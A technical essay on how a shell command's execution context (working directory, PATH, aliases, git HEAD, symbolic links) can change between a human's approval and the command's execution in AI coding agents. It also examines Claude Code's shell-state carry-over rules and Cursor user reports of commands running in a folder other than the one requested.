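# How a changed execution context alters what an approved shell command does

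## How a shell command gets its meaning, and what an approval covers

A shell is a program that reads lines of text and runs other programs based on them. The example here is Bash, the usual shell on Linux. For most of the history of shells, the person who typed a command was also responsible for it, and their terminal showed roughly where it would run. AI coding agents split these two roles. The agent, a language model connected to a terminal, writes the command. The software around the model, usually called the harness, shows the text to a person and waits for approval. Some time after the person approves, the harness passes the text to a shell.

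The text of a shell command does not fully determine what the command does. `rm -rf build` deletes a different folder depending on the directory it runs in, and a bare `git push` may send different work depending on which branch is checked out. A command's execution context is everything outside its text that helps determine what it does. This includes the working directory (the folder from which a process resolves relative paths, often written cwd) and environment variables (named text values that a process inherits from the process that started it). It also includes aliases, the active profile (the account, project or cluster that a cloud tool uses when the command names none) and HEAD, git's record of which branch or commit is checked out. Any of these can change between approval and execution.

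### From text to program

Suppose bash receives `rm -rf build`. The options tell `rm` to delete a folder with everything in it and to ask no questions.

Bash checks whether the first word is an alias, a word that the shell replaces with other text before it runs the command. According to Oregon State University's *Alias Substitution*, the shell does this before all other processing, such as expanding variables. Many people alias `rm` to `rm -i`, which prompts for confirmation before each deletion. The alias would not help here, because the `-f` later in the line cancels the `-i`.

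According to *Aliases*, a page of GNU's bash manual, the shell expands an alias when it reads a command, not when it executes it. An alias defined at the start of a line therefore has no effect on the rest of that line, and a function keeps whatever aliases were in force when bash read its definition. Non-interactive shells, such as those that run scripts, ignore aliases unless the `expand_aliases` option is on. So a person who tries a command in their own terminal before approving it may be testing something different from what the agent's shell will run.

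Next comes the search for a program. GNU's *Command Search and Execution* gives the order for a name without a slash in it:

1. Bash looks for a shell function of that name and runs it if there is one.
2. If there is none, bash looks among its built-in commands, such as `cd`.
3. If that fails too, bash goes through PATH, the environment variable listing, in order, the folders searched for a program named without a path. The first folder that holds an executable file called `rm` supplies the program.

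If bash can't find a command but a function called `command_not_found_handle` is defined, bash runs that function with the original command and its arguments. The search order also varies slightly between shells. Oregon State University's *Command Execution* describes "special" built-ins that no function can override, but bash applies this rule only in its POSIX mode, where it follows the common Unix standard.

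PATH can change during ordinary work. Python developers commonly give each project its own "virtual environment", and activating one puts that project's folder at the front of PATH. The same `pip install` command then installs packages into the project instead of the system's Python. Bash also keeps a table of the programs it has already found and searches PATH only for names missing from the table. If a new copy of a tool appears in a folder earlier in PATH, a shell that has already run the tool can keep running the old copy, while a newly started shell runs the new one.

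A command name that contains a slash skips the search. `/bin/rm` refers to that file regardless of which functions are defined or what PATH contains. `./rm` also skips the search, but which file it refers to depends on the working directory. PATH can depend on the working directory too. According to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, an empty entry in PATH means the current working directory, though this legacy feature is deprecated.

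### What the new process inherits

Once bash has found the program, it starts a new process, which inherits much that isn't in the command text. An older edition of the bash manual, hosted on manpagez, lists the shell's open files, its working directory, the mask that sets permissions on new files, and the variables and functions marked for export.

The command receives its environment variables as a copy. Their values come from system-wide files at login, each user's startup scripts and anything exported since, and many programs behave differently depending on these variables. Linux man-pages mention `TMPDIR`, which influences where programs put temporary files, `TZ`, which sets the time zone, `CC`, which selects the C compiler for tools such as `make`, and variables beginning with `LD_`, which affect how shared libraries are loaded. The page says of these effects, "Clearly there is a security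 risk here."

A person can also set a variable in the command text instead of relying on the context. For example, `TZ=UTC date` sets `TZ` for that one command, and whoever approves it can see the value.

The still-unresolved word `build` is a relative path because it does not start with a slash. According to Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the operating system starts looking for it in the working directory of the process, which the process inherited from its parent. What `rm -rf build` deletes therefore depends on that directory. An absolute path such as `/home/ana/site/build` removes this dependence, but it can still lead to a different place if the process has a different root directory from other processes or a private set of mounted file systems. Linux man-pages describe both possibilities, and containers rely on them.

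Symbolic links can also change which file a command affects. A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file or folder, and the system normally follows it without notifying the user. When the link is the last part of a path, whether the system follows it depends on the operation. According to the Linux man-pages, the system call `stat` reports on the file that the link points to, while `lstat` reports on the link itself. If `build` is a link to a folder, `rm -rf build` removes only the link, but a command that writes to `build/output.txt` changes that file in the linked folder.

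Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, put the fragility of names into a formula. Let w(I, o) be true if some untrusted user can change, during the interval I, which object the name o refers to. For a path through folders d₁ to dₙ to a file f,

w(I, /d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

where ∨ means "or". One replaceable component is enough to make the whole path replaceable, and a symbolic link brings in every component of the path it contains. Bishop and Dilger were worried about attackers. For approvals the formula needs a wider reading, with "untrusted user" replaced by anything that might repoint a name, including a deployment script, a colleague or the agent's own previous command.

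### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on what a command can read, write or reach. Unlike an approval, it does not depend on predicting what the command will do. If the policy allows writing only under `/home/ana/site`, then `rm -rf build` cannot delete a folder in another project, whatever directory it starts in and whatever the approver expected.

A sandbox protects only what is outside its boundary, so one that allows changes anywhere in `/home/ana` doesn't control which project's `build` is deleted. The sandbox is also part of the execution context, since the same command text can fail inside it and succeed outside. If the harness recomputes the permitted folders from the current directory, changing the directory also changes the sandbox's limits.

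### Shells that stay open and shells that start afresh

How much one command can change the context of the next depends on whether they run in the same shell. A program that bash starts as a separate process cannot change the shell that started it. `cd` therefore has to be built into the shell, because a separate program could change only its own directory. According to GNU, the same limit applies to subshells, the copies of itself that bash makes to run commands in parentheses, so `(cd ../firmware && ls)` does not change the main shell's directory.

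Some harnesses keep one shell open for the whole session. Running `cd ../firmware` then changes the directory where later commands run, and exported variables, aliases and functions also persist. Other harnesses start a fresh process for each command, so these changes don't carry over. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mixes the two designs by keeping some shell state between commands and dropping the rest.

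A fresh process is a weaker protection than it sounds, because much of the context does not live in the shell.

| Part of the context | Where it lives | Does a change reach a fresh process? |
|---|---|---|
| Working directory | The shell process | Only if the harness starts the new process there |
| Exported variables, including PATH | The shell process | Only if the harness passes them on |
| Aliases and remembered program locations | The shell's memory | No, though startup files may define the aliases again |
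| Symbolic links | The disk | Yes |
| HEAD | A file in the git repository | Yes |
| Active profile | Usually a configuration file, sometimes a variable | Yes, if it sits in a file |

The entries on disk are also the ones that another program can change. A second terminal can switch the branch in a checkout that both terminals use, although it cannot change the first terminal's working directory. Starting every command from a clean shell does not prevent the branch switch.

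### Text, context and effect

A little notation keeps the cases apart. Write c for the text of a command, x for the execution context and E(c, x) for the effect of running c in x. Let x₀ be the context at approval and x₁ the context at execution. Context drift is a change from x₀ to x₁ for which

E(c, x₀) ≠ E(c, x₁).

Most changes to the execution context do not affect what a command does. `rm -rf build` still deletes the same folder after time passes, someone resizes a window, or an unrelated variable is set. Which changes matter depends on the command c. For example, a new value of `TZ` does not affect `rm` but changes the output of `date`.

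*Protection Errors in Operating Systems* (Carlstedt, 1978) distinguishes an operator, a specification made of instructions, from an operation, which is what occurs when a processing system carries out that specification on particular objects. In these terms, a person at an approval prompt reads the command as an operator but is responsible for the operation that results from running it.

Suppose Ana has two projects. In `/home/ana/site`, the folder `build` holds compiled pages that one command can regenerate in a minute. In `/home/ana/firmware`, the folder `build` holds hand-written release scripts, some of which Ana has not yet committed to git. An agent is working on the site in a shell that stays open between commands, and it proposes `rm -rf build` to clear out stale pages. Ana correctly believes the session is in `site` and approves. Before the command runs, the agent runs `cd ../firmware`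 in another step to look up a version number and does not change back. The shell then runs the approved command unchanged in `firmware`, where it deletes the release scripts.

| | Working directory | Effect of `rm -rf build` |
|---|---|---|
| At approval, x₀ | `/home/ana/site` | Deletes pages that Ana can regenerate |
| At execution, x₁ | `/home/ana/firmware` | Deletes release scripts, some of them uncommitted |

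`rm` exits with a success status in both cases, so the result doesn't reveal the mistake. It would also succeed in a directory with no `build` at all, because `-f` also suppresses the error for missing files. A log that records only the command's text and exit status would therefore look the same for all three outcomes.

If the agent had proposed `rm -rf /home/ana/site/build`, the `cd` would have done no harm. This command moves the working directory out of the context x and into the command text c, where Ana can read it and it cannot change. A command can also give a program's full path, set a variable on the same line or, with many cloud tools, name the account. But links, mounts and the contents of files stay outside the text, and a command that spelled out everything it depends on would be too long for anyone to check.

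### Three failures with the same result

Ana's loss is a case of drift, but the same scripts could have gone wrong in two other ways. The description "the agent deleted the wrong folder" in an incident report would fit all three.

Suppose the shell was already in `firmware` when the prompt appeared, but Ana believed it was in `site`, perhaps because the window title still showed the old name. Here x₀ and x₁ are identical, but both differ from b, the context Ana had in mind. Her approval was wrong from the moment she gave it, because E(c, b) ≠ E(c, x₀).

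Or suppose the prompt displayed only the command's text, and Ana, with several sessions open, had no particular belief about the directory. Then her approval did not pick out an effect, because at least two contexts were compatible with everything on the screen and E differed between them. This is a failure even when the command happens to run in the right folder.

The distinction matters because each failure needs a different fix. One remedy for drift is binding, or storing parts of the execution context with an approval and refusing to run the command if they no longer match. A later case is OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose approval record came to include the context. Binding depends on revalidation, which checks the context again immediately before execution. Both would have saved Ana in the original story. Neither corrects a mistaken belief about the directory, because the check passes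 when the directory is `firmware` both at approval and at execution. Correcting that belief requires a display that reads the directory from the process that will run the command, not from another part of the interface. Adding the directory to a prompt that lacked it fixes the omission, but the displayed directory must also be correct and remain so until the command runs.

Binding also requires deciding how much context to store. A harness that stored only the working directory would miss a switched branch. One that stored every environment variable would refuse harmless commands after a window was resized, because the environment can include `COLUMNS` and `LINES`, which hold the window's size. The harness should store the part of x that E(c, x) depends on, but for an arbitrary command, nobody can determine that part from the text.

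### Three kinds of approval

So far Ana has given a one-time approval, which lets one command run once. The context can drift between the prompt and the run. That wait is usually short, but a prompt can sit unanswered through a lunch break while another session works in the same folder. Agents may also propose several commands together. If a batch begins with `cd ../firmware` and ends with `rm -rf build`, the deletion will run in a different context from the one on screen when Ana approves the batch, so Ana has to work out in advance where the earlier commands will leave the shell.

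Approving every command is tiresome, and after many prompts a person is probably not reading each one closely, so harnesses also offer approvals that last longer. A session approval covers matching commands until the agent session ends. A standing rule, such as an allowlist entry, is stored and lets matching commands run without asking. It may stay in force for months and across projects.

Session approvals and standing rules both lengthen the time between approving a command and running it. A session approval given at x₀ covers runs at x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, so consent based on what Ana saw at x₀ is sound only if the effect remains acceptable in every one of them. Each command run in between may change the context. With a one-time approval, Ana is looking at the screen near the time of the run and may notice that the directory is wrong, but a standing rule removes the prompt that would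 give her that chance.

One objection to this account is that people who put `git status` on an allowlist mean that it may run anywhere, so there is no original context to drift from. This seems right for commands that only read, and it gives a workable test for an allowlist entry: would E(c, x) be acceptable in every context the agent could plausibly reach? `git status` comes close to passing, provided PATH leads to the real git. `rm -rf build` fails because whether it is harmless depends on the folder it runs in. But a "don't ask again" button looks the same for both commands, and a harness that matches only on text has no record of whether the user meant to approve the command everywhere or only in the current context.

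### Time of check to time of use

Operating-system security has had a name for this kind of problem for about fifty years. In a 1974 paper on the integrity of IBM's OS/VS2, W. S. McPhee described a gap between when a system checks that a request is valid and when it acts on the request, during which another task can change what was checked. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues quote the passage in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*. Carlstedt's annotated bibliography of March 1978 lists "time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem" among the key terms of McPhee's paper, and indexes a "time-of-check-to-time-of-use error" under a report on inconsistent data values by Bisbey, Popek and Carlstedt. The usual abbreviation is now TOCTOU, though older papers use TOCTTOU.

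Bishop and Dilger define the flaw as a program checking some characteristic of an object and then acting as though that characteristic still holds when it no longer does. In one subclass, the binding flaw, a name comes to refer to a different object. Ana's `build` is an example, because the name stayed the same but came to refer to another folder.

An approval prompt differs from the classic TOCTOU setting in three ways. First, the check is made by a person, who may never have considered the variable that mattered, so two of the failures above are not strictly TOCTOU. Second, the interval between check and use is much longer. Researchers on file races were once reassured that the window was only a few milliseconds, but an approval can precede execution by minutes and a standing rule by months. Third, no attacker is needed. McPhee had deliberate changes in mind, but an agent's routine cleanup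 can also change what an approved command does.

Checking again just before use shortens the interval between check and use but doesn't eliminate it. Repeating the check many times may not solve the problem either. Tsafrir and colleagues recount that Dean and Hu proposed such a scheme in 2004, and that within a year it was defeated by an attack that could beat every repetition. Tsafrir and colleagues wanted the check and the use to behave as a single step. Accidental drift is easier to guard against than a determined attacker, and one late check will catch most of it.

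Closing the gap completely requires not relying on a name that can be repointed. Bishop and Dilger contrast path names, which the system looks up each time they are used, with file descriptors. A file descriptor is a process's reference to a file it has already opened, and no other process can redirect it. A harness can use one for the working directory by opening the folder, showing that folder to the approver and starting the command from it. Git branches have no equivalent, because a branch name is meant to point to different commits over time, but a commit hash comes close because it identifies one fixed state of the files.

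## Claude Code: which shell state carries over from one command to the next

Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, but it carries some state from one command to the next. The part that runs commands is called the Bash tool. Anthropic's documentation, as it stood in December 2026, gives these rules for it:

| State | What the next command gets |
|---|---|
| Working directory | The directory where the last command ended, if that command met certain conditions |
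| Environment variables | Nothing that an earlier command exported |
| Aliases, functions and shell options | Those that Claude Code copied from the user's start-up file, `~/.bashrc` for Bash or `~/.zshrc` for Zsh |

Earlier versions of Claude Code carried over more shell state. According to early model instructions reproduced in *BashTool*, a third-party guide, all commands shared one shell session, and variables, virtual environments and the current directory persisted. The instructions also asked the model to use absolute paths and avoid `cd`, so whether the directory stayed the same depended on the model following them. By 10 April 2026, Anthropic's documentation described each command as running in a separate process.

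### When a `cd` carries over

A `cd` in the main session affects later commands only if it runs in a foreground command that exits with status 0 and leaves the shell inside the project directory or another directory the user has added, for example with `--add-dir`. If the command leaves the shell anywhere else, Claude Code goes back to the project directory and adds the line `Shell cwd was reset to <dir>` to the command's result.

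This rule would have saved Ana's release scripts if she had started Claude Code in `/home/ana/site`. The agent's `cd ../firmware` would have ended outside the project, so Claude Code would have returned the shell to `site`, and `rm -rf build` would have run there. If she had also added `firmware` with `--add-dir`, the shell would have stayed in `firmware` and the command would have deleted the scripts. Claude Code prints the reset line only when it undoes a move, so Ana would have had to notice the earlier `cd` herself.

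The April documentation gives only the condition about which directory the command ends in. The conditions about exit status and running in the foreground were either added later or already in force but undocumented. Because of the exit status condition, `cd importer && npm run lint`, which checks the code style in a subfolder, leaves the next command in `importer` only if the check passes. If the check finds a problem and exits with an error, the next command starts where this one did. Claude Code also normally moves a foreground command to the background when it reaches its timeout, two minutes by default, and a `cd` inside it then does not carry over. In that case, at least, the result includes a notice that the session's directory has not changed.

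Subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task, now never carry a directory over. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), version 2.1.97 of 8 April fixed a bug in which some subagents leaked their working directory back to the parent session's Bash tool. The bug affected subagents with a directory of their own, including those working in a separate git worktree (a second checkout of the same repository). Before the fix, a person could approve a command in the main conversation and have it run in a folder that only the subagent had been using, a case of context drift with no `cd` in that conversation.

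### How a standing rule loses its directory

Suppose Ana's site has two packages. In `web`, `npm test` runs quick checks. In `importer`, the same command empties a database on Ana's machine and refills it with sample records.

1. The agent proposes `cd web && npm test`, and Ana chooses "Always allow".
2. The agent runs `cd ../importer && ls` to look at some files. The command succeeds and ends inside the project, so the new directory carries over.
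3. The agent runs `npm test`. A standing rule matches, no prompt appears, and the script empties the database.

Whether step 3 runs without prompting Ana depends on the version. Before 2.1.77, released on 17 March 2026, "Always allow" could save one rule for the whole string `cd web && npm test`. That rule would not have matched a bare `npm test`, so Ana would have seen a prompt. Anthropic treated saving the whole string as a bug, because the long rules rarely matched anything again and people kept getting the same prompts. Claude Code now saves rules for the separate parts of a compound command. This makes the rules useful, but the rule for `npm test` no longer limits the command to the directory Ana approved. The old behaviour protected her only by accident, and I don't expect many users to want it back.

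The prompts for compound commands have also changed. Before version 2.1.69 (5 March), a command that began with a `cd` to an outside folder could produce a prompt that offered only to allow reading from that folder, without showing the command chained after it. In April, Anthropic removed the prompts for a `cd` to the project directory at the start of a command (version 2.1.111) and for `cd <current-directory> && git …`, where the `cd` does nothing (version 2.1.113). Both changes seem right for approvals, since a command that names its full directory is easier to judge than one that leaves it out.

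### Keeping the directory fixed, or moving it on purpose

Setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_BASH_MAINTAIN_PROJECT_WORKING_DIR` to 1 stops the working directory from carrying over, so every Bash command starts in the project directory. ClaudeLog's *Claude Code release notes* lists the setting under version 1.0.18. A user's blog post, *If you find Claude Code struggle with working dir*, recommends it because a lasting `cd` confuses the user and Claude writes later steps without accounting for the new directory.

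With the setting on, step 3 of Ana's example runs `npm test` in `/home/ana/site`. That may fail or run a different test script, but the result no longer depends on the agent's earlier `cd` commands. The setting does not restrict a `cd` within a single command, so `cd importer && npm test` still reaches the database. Anthropic explains that a variable set in a shell lasts for that terminal session, while one in a settings file applies every time Claude Code runs. If Ana sets it in one terminal and opens another the next day, the working directory will carry over between commands again.

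Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026) introduced the `/cd` command, added in version 2.1.169, which moves the whole session to another working directory. Claude Code asks whether to trust the new directory if the user has not worked there before, and it adds that directory's `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions, to the conversation. It also moves the session's records so that the user can later resume from the new directory. Unlike a shell `cd`, `/cd` is typed by the user, who is likely to remember it. It still changes what relative paths refer to, so an approval from before the move is worth checking again.

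The agent can also use the EnterWorktree tool to switch the session to another checkout of the repository. If that checkout is outside Claude Code's own worktree folder, the session's write access moves there too, and the switch has required approval since version 2.1.206. Earlier versions switched without a prompt.

### Variables that disappear, and variables that were there all along

An `export` in one command has no effect on the next. This removes one source of drift, but it can mislead someone who approves commands with an ordinary terminal in mind. Suppose the agent runs `export DB=scratch` and then `./reset-db`, and the script uses the main database when `DB` is unset. The approver would expect the script to reset the scratch database, but it resets the main one because the second command never had the variable. Writing `DB=scratch ./reset-db` avoids the problem.

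Since version 2.1.98, released on 9 April 2026, Claude Code has prompted the user for approval even for a read-only command if the command starts by setting a variable, unless that variable is known to be safe, such as `LANG` or `TZ`.

Variables set before Claude Code starts do carry over to its commands. Anthropic advises users to activate a Python virtual environment before launching it. A user who wants variables in every command can also name a shell script in `CLAUDE_ENV_FILE`, or fill that file from a hook, a program that Claude Code runs when a set event occurs. Version 2.1.83 of 25 March added a hook event for directory changes, meant for tools such as direnv, which loads different variables in different folders. With such a hook, a `cd` can change the environment as well as the directory.

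How a person starts Claude Code can change what a command name refers to. Since version 2.1.21 (28 January), the VS Code extension has activated a project's Python environment automatically, so that `python` and `pip` use the intended interpreter. Until version 2.1.78 (17 March), opening VS Code from the macOS Dock could leave the Bash tool unable to find programs installed with the package manager Homebrew. Since version 2.1.91 (2 April), plugins can also supply programs that the agent can run by name, without a path.

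### Aliases in two shells

Claude Code reads Ana's start-up file, saves the resulting aliases, functions and shell options in a "shell snapshot", and applies them to the commands it runs. Without this, Bash would by default ignore her aliases, because Claude Code's shell is non-interactive. According to ClaudeLog, version 1.0.48 moved the snapshots from `/tmp` to `~/.claude` to make Bash calls more reliable. Since version 2.1.51 (24 February 2026), Claude Code by default no longer starts a login shell when it has a snapshot. An alias that Ana adds to `~/.bashrc` after Claude Code has taken the snapshot should not be available to commands that use that snapshot.

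The copy can also differ from Ana's terminal from the start. It leaves out aliases that she typed by hand or defined in a file that `~/.bashrc` does not load. Many `~/.bashrc` files, including the standard one on Ubuntu, begin with a check that skips the rest of the file if the shell is not interactive. Aliases defined below that check exist in Ana's terminal but should be missing from Claude Code's shell. Before version 2.1.47, released on 18 February, the copy also left out functions whose names begin with two underscores.

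Suppose Ana's `~/.bashrc` has such a test, and below it the line `alias rm='trash-put'`, which makes `rm` move files to the trash. She runs `rm old-notes.txt` in her terminal, finds the file in the trash, restores it, and approves the same command for the agent.

| Command text | In Ana's terminal | In Claude Code's shell |
|---|---|---|
| `rm old-notes.txt` | Moves the file to the trash | Deletes the file |
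| `command rm old-notes.txt` | Deletes the file | Deletes the file |
| `/bin/rm old-notes.txt` | Deletes the file | Deletes the file |

`command` is a Bash built-in that runs the program whose name follows it, without looking for a function of that name. It normally avoids aliases as well, because the program's name is no longer the first word. If Ana had tested either of the longer forms, she would have seen the deletion she was about to approve.

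`command` still uses PATH to find a program, so the same command can run different programs in different shells. Suppose Ana starts Claude Code and then activates a virtual environment in a second terminal. Activation changes PATH only in that terminal, so `command python` runs the project's interpreter there, with the project's packages, but runs the system's Python in Claude Code's shell. The full path `/home/ana/site/.venv/bin/python` refers to the same file in both shells, but that file is often a symbolic link to an interpreter elsewhere, and variables such as `PYTHONPATH` can change which modules it loads.

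Ana could also ask the agent to run `type rm` or `type python`. The built-in `type` reports whether a name is an alias, a function, a built-in or a file, and the agent would run it in the same shell as its other commands. The more familiar `which` has been less dependable, since it can itself be an alias or a function. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the Bash tool to clear any inherited alias or function named `which`, so that `which` runs the system's command or Zsh's built-in.

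On macOS and Linux, `find` and `grep` in Claude Code's shell run embedded versions of two other search programs, bfs and ugrep. When the agent repeats a search that Ana tested in her terminal, it may therefore use a different program, though the results should be the same for most searches.

Full paths can also complicate permission checks, which are based on the command's text. Until 9 November 2026, Claude Code checked paths less fully for `/bin/cp` and `/bin/mv` than for plain `cp` and `mv`, even though the `/bin/` forms were clearer to a human approver.

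### How much state to carry over

Carrying state over helps because commands then work as they do in the user's own terminal. If the agent's shell lacks the project's Python environment, tests fail for reasons unrelated to the code, and the agent may try to fix code that isn't broken. Command Code, another coding agent, switched to running the user's shell in interactive mode so that aliases and functions would work. Anthropic's *Bash tool* still describes a persistent design for developers who build their own agents. The developer's application keeps one Bash process alive, so both the directory and the variables last from one call to the next.

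Starting each command with a clean shell state leaves fewer influences that the approver cannot see. The older tool sudo goes further by resetting most of the environment before it runs an authorised command. Starting clean also makes commands longer, because they have to name their directories and variables.

For approvals, whether shell state changes during the session matters more than how much of it there is. An alias in the snapshot affects every command in the same way, so Ana can check it once. But when the working directory carries over, each command depends on the ones before it, including whether they succeeded and how long they took. The persistent `cd` is therefore the weakest part of Claude Code's arrangement. It is also the easiest to drop, because the agent can write the directory into each command. Showing the current directory in the prompt would also help, provided it is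 correct, but Cursor sometimes showed the wrong one.

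## Cursor: commands that ran outside the directory shown

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The agent runs commands through the Shell tool and can use the `working_directory` argument to set the folder where a command starts. Setting the folder for each command should prevent an earlier `cd` from affecting later ones. But from April 2026, Cursor users reported that the tool accepted the argument and ran the command in a different folder. Several added that it then printed the requested folder as the current directory.

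In most of these cases, the shell was in the wrong folder from the start, so those cases are not context drift. They resemble the case where Ana believed the session was in `site` when the shell was already in `firmware`, except that here the software caused the user's false belief.

### The reports

Most of the reports are in three threads on Cursor's forum: *Shell tool does not reliably honor working_directory*, *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces*, and *Shell working_directory parameter doesn't affect things inside the sandbox*. A workspace is the set of folders open in one Cursor window, and a multi-root workspace has several top-level folders. Some users gave only the date of their Cursor build, so their reports may be somewhat later than the dates below.

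| Version and date (2026) | Workspace | Requested directory | Where the command ran | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.10, by about 20 April | One project | Its `backend` subfolder | The project's top folder | None beyond the wrong location |
| 3.1.17, build of 19 April | 20 repositories | `repo-b` | `repo-a`, first in the list | New files in the wrong repository |
| 3.5.17, build of 20 May | Seven repositories | `repo-B` | `repo-A`, first in the list | Git output about the wrong repository |
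| 3.11.13, build of 10 July | Two worktrees of one repository | `repo-feature` | `repo` | A reset and a merge changed the wrong branch |
| 3.16.17, 16 August | A subfolder of a larger git repository | The repository's top folder | The subfolder | Git looked for a path that did not exist |
| 3.17.8, after 16 August | 17 folders | `project_beta` | `project_alpha`, the main folder | An empty history for files in `project_beta` |
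| 3.18.9, build of 27 August | One repository, with the sandbox on | A subfolder | The starting folder | Confusion for the agent |

These user reports don't show how often the fault occurs, because people post on a bug forum when something goes wrong, and nobody counted the commands that ran in the right place. One user of 3.1.17 saw the fault in only one project directory, and Cursor's staff could not reproduce it at first. But they later confirmed it from their own logs, and users reported it on both macOS and Linux.

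In the August case involving the larger repository, the agent asked to run git in the top folder and gave it a path relative to that folder, `nested/workspace/`. The command was actually running in that subfolder, so git looked for `nested/workspace/nested/workspace/` and printed a warning, which doesn't always happen when a command runs in the wrong folder.

### Why the footer matters

After a command, the Shell tool prints a footer with "Current directory:" and a path. The user with 20 repositories had asked the agent to create some folders and files in `repo-b`. The agent sent one command that used relative paths to create them and then list the result. The command ran in the wrong repository, although the footer showed `repo-b`. The listing still succeeded because it looked in the same repository where the command had just created the files.

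The footer showed the requested directory, which is the path the agent had passed in. Its label read as if Cursor had measured the directory by reading it from the running process, for example with `pwd`, which prints the shell's working directory. The footer would have shown the same path wherever the command ran, so neither the agent nor the user could discover the error from it.

The rest of the output did not always reveal the problem either. The user of 3.17.8 had asked for a review of code in `project_beta`, but the agent's `git log` searched another repository and returned nothing, which is also what git prints for a file with no history. The 3.5.17 user's agent did get visible errors, such as git failing to find a commit. But according to that user's report, *Shell working_directory ignored in multi-repo workspaces*, the agent trusted the footer and looked for other explanations.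 It searched more branches and even questioned the commit number, although the user had warned it that the starting directory was misleading.

### How users found the real directory

The simplest test was to run `pwd` with a `working_directory` argument and compare the two paths. The first reporter also had Python print its own current directory, which gave the same wrong answer as `pwd`. The 3.17.8 user ran four calls in a row:

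1. `pwd`, with `project_beta` requested, printed `project_alpha`.
2. `pwd`, with a third folder requested, also printed `project_alpha`.
3. `cd` to `project_beta`, followed by `pwd` in the same command, printed `project_beta`.
4. `pwd` with no request printed `project_alpha` again.

The third call shows that the shell could reach the folder, so neither a wrong path nor missing permission explains the first two. The fourth contradicts another claim in the footer, that the working directory persists between calls. In Claude Code, a successful `cd` to another folder in the project would have carried over to the next call. Someone who moves between the two products can therefore approve the same pair of commands and get different results.

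Other users checked files by full path. The user on 3.5.17 had the agent read `repo-B/.git/HEAD` and found a different branch from the one `git status` had just reported, so `git status` must have run elsewhere. For the misplaced files, a directory listing found them in `repo-a` and nothing in `repo-b`. These checks are better evidence than running `pwd` in a later call, which shows only where that call ran.

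### A correct check followed by a reset in the wrong folder

The worst damage in these reports happened in a repository with two checkouts (worktrees), `repo` on the branch `dev` and `repo-feature` on the branch `feature`. The agent asked for every command to run in `repo-feature`. It ran `git reset --hard origin/feature`, which makes the checked-out branch and its files match the server's copy of `feature`, and then merged `main`. Both commands ran in `repo`, so they rewrote `dev`.

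Git's reflog, its local record of where each branch has pointed, showed both operations under `dev`. The server's copy did not change, but only because git rejected the push that followed.

In this user's sessions, read-only commands such as `git branch --show-current` often ran in the requested worktree, but commands that needed approval ran in the workspace's main folder. A careful person could have asked the agent to confirm the branch, seen the right answer, and approved a reset that then ran on another branch, because the reset ran in a separate process in a different folder.

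Another user in the multi-root thread saw a different pattern, in which Cursor ignored the directory when a call did not ask for full permissions. The August report about the sandbox is consistent with this. But according to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the commands that need approval are the ones that run outside the sandbox, so if this pattern holds, approved commands should have been less likely to run in the wrong directory. The two patterns are hard to reconcile without knowing which of the git commands ran in the sandbox.

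### What Cursor's staff confirmed

Cursor's staff first suspected the language model. They told the first reporter that directory problems had more often come from how a model wrote its arguments, and asked for a test with Claude as well as GPT-5.4. This was a reasonable guess. *Stateless Tools* advises setting up projects so that every command can run from one directory, because Anthropic's older Sonnet 3.7 model was very bad at keeping track of the current directory. In *CD Issues*, Cursor's staff had acknowledged that the agent in Cursor 2.0 sometimes tracked the directory incorrectly on Windows.

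According to the logs, both models had sent the right folder and Cursor had run the command in the workspace's top folder anyway, so the models were not the cause. The staff could not reproduce the fault on the latest version and asked the user to update, but it was still there in 3.1.15. They then thought Nightly, Cursor's early test build, might already contain a fix. The user tried Nightly 3.1.17, but it failed too, and the staff passed the case on for further investigation.

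In the multi-root thread, staff later confirmed the bug, said they had found the root cause, and promised to post when a fix shipped. As of 23 November, they had not described the cause or named a fixed version there. The highest version in the reports is 3.18.9, and Cursor had reached 3.23 by 1 October, so it is unclear from them whether current versions still have the bug.

Cursor fixed some related problems. In *Terminal working directory fails to follow active workspace changes*, staff announced a fix for terminals that users open themselves in the Agents window, which are separate from the Shell tool. NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail* describes a flaw in versions before 3.0 that let the `working_directory` argument widen the area where a sandboxed command could write.

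For the Shell tool, users have had to rely on workarounds that put the directory in the command, where an approver can read it. Staff endorsed starting each command with `cd` and an absolute path, followed by `&&`, so that the rest runs only if the `cd` succeeds. In *Git Graph + Agent*, which covers related faults in version 3.7.36, they recommended `git -C childB log`, which names the repository.

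### Would showing the measured directory have been enough?

The request for a better display is older than these reports. In *Show CWD in composer UI*, a user of version 0.50.7 complained that Cursor made the directory clear only after a command had run, when it was too late to object.

Suppose Ana opens `firmware` and `site` in one Cursor window, with `firmware` first. The agent proposes `rm -rf build` and asks to run it in `/home/ana/site`. If the prompt shows the requested directory, Ana approves, and the command deletes the release scripts in `/home/ana/firmware/build`. If the prompt shows the measured directory, `/home/ana/firmware`, she has the information she needs to refuse, which would probably be enough to prevent the deletion in a case this simple.

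This depends on Cursor showing a prompt, though. Since version 3.6 of 29 May, Cursor has recommended a mode called Auto-review, which runs allowlisted commands immediately and puts other shell commands in the sandbox when it can. A separate protection stops the agent from deleting files automatically, so Cursor might well ask Ana about `rm`. But a command that only creates folders inside the workspace could run without anyone seeing a directory first.

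Ana would also have to notice the difference. One user in the multi-root thread had neighbouring repositories called `rocci` and `rocci-app`, and the agent began inspecting the wrong one before it had requested any directory. A measured path would have been the only clue, and the two names are easy to confuse.

The worktree case is harder because a separate `pwd` call might have behaved like the other read-only commands and returned `repo-feature`. The prompt would then have shown real `pwd` output and still misled the approver. To avoid this, Cursor would have to start the shell, read its directory, show that directory to the user, and run the approved command in the same shell.

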